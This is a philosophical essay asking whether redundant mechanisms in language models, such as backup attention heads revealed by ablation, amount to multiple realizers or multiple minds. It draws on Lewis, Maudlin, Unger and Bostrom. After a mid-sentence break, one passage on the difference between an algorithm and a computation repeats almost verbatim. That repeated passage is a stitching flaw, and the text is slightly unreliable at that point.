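A frozen network gains no new mechanisms when a researcher overwrites one of its parts, so it seems to follow that R was a realizer of F all along. *Many, but almost one* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1993) examines an argument of the same form by the philosopher Peter Geach. A cat called Tibbles sits alone on a mat and has 1,000 hairs. If someone plucked one hair, what remained would clearly be a cat. Plucking a hair doesn't create a cat, so everything in Tibbles except that hair must have been a cat already. The same reasoning applies to every other hair, so there are at least 1,001 cats on the mat, counting Tibbles.

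Lewis replies that plucking the hair turns the smaller thing from part of a cat into a whole cat. That cat is Tibbles, so no new cat appears. Likewise, an ablation may turn R from most of a realizer into a whole one, without R having been a second realizer before. The case that R was already a realizer is weaker than the case that the smaller thing was already a cat, because plucking a hair leaves the rest of the cat as it was, while ablating a head changes what later heads do.

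The premise is especially doubtful for a dormant backup. Gong and colleagues give the example of head 10.6, which contributed 0.07 to the logit difference in the intact network and 0.21 after the name movers were removed. A randomly chosen head's contribution stayed near zero. Head 10.6 was already helping a little, but 0.07 is less than 3 percent of the intact network's logit difference. The premise is even more doubtful for a counterweight, which was opposing the answer before the ablation, as Ahmad and colleagues found for several later components.

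A defender can still say that the capacity was present, and that capacity is what matters for a mind. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, tests a closely related idea with an imaginary machine called Olympia. Its memory is a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. Suppose some program would produce a toothache if run on a particular starting pattern of troughs. Maudlin works out in advance every change the program would make in that run. A simple arm then moves along the row, filling and emptying the troughs in the right order.

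The arm alone does not run the program, because it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. So Maudlin adds many complete clockwork copies of a machine that does run it. A block of wood jams each copy, and a chain connects the block to a float in one of the troughs. If a trough held something unexpected, its float would move, the chain would pull out the block, and that copy would take over from the arm. Olympia now responds correctly to every starting pattern, which is what running the program requires. But on the expected pattern, no float moves, so every copy stays jammed.

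This is awkward for computationalists, who hold that running the right program is enough for consciousness. They must say that Olympia has a toothache when the copies are attached and none when they are missing, although the same physical events occur in both cases. They must also say that a thin piece of metal hanging between the motionless gears would end the toothache, because it would jam the copies if they were released. Maudlin finds this incredible. He assumes that a conscious state depends only on the physical activity at the time, and concludes that a computational theory of consciousness is impossible. *Conscious Computations*, a reply to Maudlin, objects that he confuses the algorithm that computes a function with the computations that actually take place. An algorithm covers what would happen on every input, while a computation is what happens on one of them. By that distinction,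 the jammed copies belong to Olympia's algorithm but play no part in this computation.

An algorithm covers what would happen on every input, while a computation is what happens on one input. By that distinction, the jammed copies belong to Olympia's algorithm but not to this computation.

Maudlin contrasts computationalists with functionalists who care about the causal structure that produces behaviour. For these functionalists, machinery that plays no causal role in a run makes no difference to the mental states in that run, so a ready but unused mechanism is not a second realizer. Computationalists do think unused capacity matters, but this doesn't help the argument much. The jammed copies matter to them because they make the arm's movements count as a run of the program, but the copies don't run the program a second time. A dormant backup might likewise help determine which computation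 a network performs without performing it a second time.

Unlike the idle copies, a backup head is active in the intact network, although its activity there is not F. On every prompt, it computes its attention and writes an output, and the name movers' signals affect what it writes.

Unused capacity more plausibly matters for abilities than for experiences. Maudlin grants that a person's intelligence, unlike a tickle, seems to depend on what they would do in other circumstances. If F is an ability, a network with a dormant backup may well have two ways of exercising it. But Maudlin adds that people exercise abilities in particular acts, and it would be odd if moving a piece of metal that plays no part in an act made that act stupid instead of intelligent. The premise is therefore true of a dormant backup if it means only that the network had a second way available, but not in the sense that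 matters for a mental state occurring now.

### Two mechanisms, and the units for counting them

The mechanism that includes A needs its own test. On the name task, the network kept a logit difference of 2.27 without the backups, so the name movers work well without them. But the name movers again relied on the rest of the network, including the heads that detect the repeated name. Neither group is enough by itself, so there are at most two routes that share their early stages.

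The routes may also be too alike to count as different kinds of realizer. Gong and colleagues found that how much a head attends to each name in the intact network distinguished the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.96. This similarity is a problem for a claim of multiple realization, which requires mechanisms that work differently. The argument about the number of minds needs the mechanisms to be separate, but not different in kind. Two people with exactly similar brains would have the same kind of realizer, and most of us would still count two minds.

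The number of separate mechanisms in a network depends on the unit used to count them. Suppose four neurons each add 1 to a total, and the network answers correctly if the total is at least 2.

| Unit | Smallest sets that are enough | Most sets with no shared unit |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 6 | 2 |
| Two blocks of two neurons | 2 | 2 |
| One block of three and one of one | 1 | 1 |
| All four together | 1 | 1 |

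The network is the same in every row. If its units were only a researcher's choice, the number of realizers would be too. The best reply is that some units are natural, and recent work supports treating neurons as natural units.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that a network's own neurons are its understandable building blocks. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons' behavior is predictable and easy to describe concisely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* had already reported that a model's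 computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the learned features that many researchers use instead.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it is about who wrote one of the Gospels. Someone who looked only at this neuron's inputs would think it had two unrelated jobs, although it adds the same word in both cases.

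So natural units don't determine what counts as one function. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on what researchers regard as "one thing", for instance, on whether they group similar idioms from two languages. In the image models Cammarata trained, a small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. Researchers who counted by neurons would then find more mechanisms for recognising cars in the larger network, even if both networks recognise cars in much the same way.

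The number of neurons a model uses also grows with its size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to prevent their loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. The 2.9 percent limit comes from a sparsity test by Tigges and colleagues that set the discarded neurons to zero, so this evidence about natural units itself depends on an ablation method. A neuron that a model can do without on one token may also be essential on the next.

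One of Shone and Dunlap's findings looks more promising for the argument. They report that models recall facts through several interpretable paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But the result would be the same whether each path supplies the whole answer or only part of it. There are several realizers only if each path supplies the whole answer, and establishing that would require testing each path with the others removed.

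### From a function to a mind

The last premise relies on what *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* calls computational sufficiency, the thesis that the right kind of computational structure is enough for a mind. Many cognitive scientists accept this thesis, but it is controversial. The philosopher John Searle argues that a computation could duplicate human abilities without producing a mind, and Maudlin's argument is also an objection to the thesis, at least for consciousness.

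Even those who accept the thesis have no reason to think that finding a name in a sentence involves the right kind of structure. A defender of the argument can treat the name task as a model of a more important case and let F be whatever computation is enough for a mental state. The final premise is then true by definition, but the earlier ones are harder to establish, because we can infer little from eleven attention heads about whether a network contains a second complete version of a computation that might involve most of its parts.

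Having redundant parts is also different from having redundant minds. People have two kidneys and may have two routes for reading a word, but nobody concludes that they are two people. Suppose that a mental state requires ten steps in sequence, and that the network has two mechanisms for each step, either of which is enough. There are then 2¹⁰ complete routes. If each route counted as a candidate for the mental state, redundancy in ten small functions would produce 1,024 candidates, although any three of them would include at least two that share a mechanism.

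### Overlapping candidates without redundancy

Such candidates arise even where nothing is redundant. Peter Unger raised the problem of the many in 1980, using clouds as an example. A cloud is a mass of droplets that thins out gradually at the edges, so many slightly different collections of droplets could equally well be the cloud. If they are all clouds, there are millions where we saw one, and if none of them is, there is no cloud.

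The same happens in a network. Suppose that five heads contribute 3, 2, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 to the right answer, and none of them responds to the others, so none is a backup for another. It is still unclear whether the three weakest belong to the mechanism, and including or excluding each of them gives eight candidate mechanisms. This problem arises even without ablation. Using natural units doesn't remove it, because droplets are natural units and it is still unclear which of them belong to the cloud.

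The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* surveys the solutions philosophers have proposed. Some philosophers deny that there are any clouds, and others accept that there are millions. Lewis defends two solutions that keep the ordinary count. One is that we have never decided exactly which collection the word "cloud" refers to. Every reasonable way of deciding would pick exactly one, so "there is one cloud" is true whichever we choose. The other is that the candidates overlap so much that they are almost identical, and for most purposes we count almost identical things as one.

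Under the second solution, redundancy could add to the argument by supplying candidates that overlap much less. GPT-2 small with its three name movers and GPT-2 small without them share 141 of 144 heads, so they are almost one, like the cats. But if both routes to the right name include the 13 heads that detect the repeated name and steer attention away from it, the route through the name movers has 16 heads and the route through the backups has 21. The routes then share only 13 of the 24 heads that appear in either, or 54 percent.

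Lewis also gives an example of this kind, in which Fred's house might or might not include the attached garage. The two candidates are too different to be almost identical, so Lewis falls back on the first solution: Fred has one house whether or not the garage is part of it. Lewis adds that we sometimes count only things that don't overlap. If someone draws both diagonals of a square and asks how many triangles there are, four is a reasonable answer, even though the small triangles combine to form larger ones.

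By that rule, the two routes to the right name count as one. But according to the encyclopedia, we don't count everything this way. There can be three ways to get from home to the office even if they all start down the same driveway. In this respect, mechanisms, considered as ways of performing a function, seem to be like routes, and minds like houses and cats. A network could therefore have two ways of performing F and still be only one candidate for a mind.

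This solution may not work for minds. In a later essay, *The Mental Problems of the Many*, Unger argues that conventions about counting work well for clouds and even for digestion. We can harmlessly say that billions of overlapping bodies are each digesting the same piece of chocolate. It is much harder to believe that billions of overlapping brains are each producing a separate experience of its taste, since the number of experiences doesn't seem to be up to us. Unger suggests that all of these brains might produce a single self, "rather redundantly", and thinks the problem counts in favour of views on which the mind is more than a complex physical thing.

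The right answer must also apply to ordinary brains, whose boundaries are unclear. Anyone who counts one mind in such a brain despite the overlap needs a further reason to count two in a network whose routes overlap heavily.

### When duplicated computation duplicates experience

A possible reason is that the duplicated parts are physically independent. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences rather than sharing one, a view he calls Duplication. If they shared one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. And if the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already, so nobody could ever cause any pain, which Bostrom considers unacceptable.

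He then asks when the second experience begins. He imagines a computer that runs a conscious program, with each of its wires and components split lengthwise. Imagining a plane down the middle of a wire changes nothing, and neither can moving the two halves apart if they are already insulated from each other. So the second experience must begin when someone inserts the insulation. Before that, current could get around a blockage in one half by flowing through the other. Afterwards, each half would carry out its own computation if the two received different inputs.

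Bostrom next considers a computer with two copies of each basic component, where each pair's outputs merge before reaching the next pair. This does not duplicate the experience, because the computation in a single logic gate is far too simple to support an experience. Added circuitry produces a second experience only if it is comprehensive enough to have produced the experience by itself and stays insulated from the original for long enough.

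If the ten-step network merges the outputs of its two mechanisms after each step, it is like the computer with paired components, and its 1,024 routes give only one experience. A second experience would require two lines of computation that stay separate through enough of the steps. This is difficult in transformers because every head writes to the same residual stream.

Self-repair also counts against independence. A later head can compensate for a missing one only if its output depends, directly or through other components, on the missing head's output. So evidence that a head is a backup is also evidence that it isn't insulated from the head it backs up.

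Bostrom does allow for a fraction of an experience, such as 0.85, if the insulation between the two halves works only with some probability or if components respond correctly only by chance. That fraction measures how reliably a system carries out a whole computation. It would be a mistake to apply it to a backup that restores 85 percent of a lost logit difference, because that percentage measures how much one part adds to an output.

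### The version that survives

The strongest version of the argument does not rely on dormant backups or on any claim that the mechanisms work differently. Let P and Q be two groups of components in one network.

1. On ordinary inputs, P and Q each carry out the whole of F at the same time.
2. Neither computation depends on the other.
3. Carrying out F is enough for a mental state.
4. Two independent computations of F produce two instances of that state.

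The network therefore has two instances of the state, but not necessarily two minds, because Bostrom leaves open whether one person could have two indistinguishable experiences at the same time. P and Q may share their inputs and the final step that combines their answers, but little in between.

Experiments could test the first two premises. The other two are philosophical, and no ablation can establish them.

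| Result needed | Explanation it would rule out |
|---|---|
| F survives the removal of P and the removal of Q, but not the removal of both | The rest of the network performs F without either |
| Q does the same thing whether or not P is present, and the reverse | One is a dormant backup or a counterweight for the other |
| The results hold for zeros, means, resampled values and the best constant | The replacement supplies part of the mechanism |
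| If P and Q receive information about different inputs, each computes its own answer over many layers | The two groups are parallel parts of one computation |
| The same tests find no such pair in networks that lack one | The search would find a pair in almost any network |

The last result matters because a search through many groups of components may well find a pair that looks right by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this danger to a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using standard methods without correction for the number of comparisons, the researchers found activity in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. Several interpretability methods, including some that use interventions, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random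 weights. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every finding against explicit alternatives.

The main alternative here is a single computation with many overlapping parts. The backup heads fit this description better than they fit two independent computations, because they share most of their earlier stages with the name movers and some respond to the name movers. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 hardly respond, but they contribute far too little to perform the function alone. The argument requires simultaneous overdetermination, which Mueller had not seen demonstrated in a large language model even for a small function.

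Researchers could check the tests on a network built to contain two independent computations. They could run two copies of a small transformer side by side on the same input, average their outputs, and treat the pair as one network. The tests should detect both computations. The researchers could then add connections between the copies a few at a time and note when the tests first detect only one computation.
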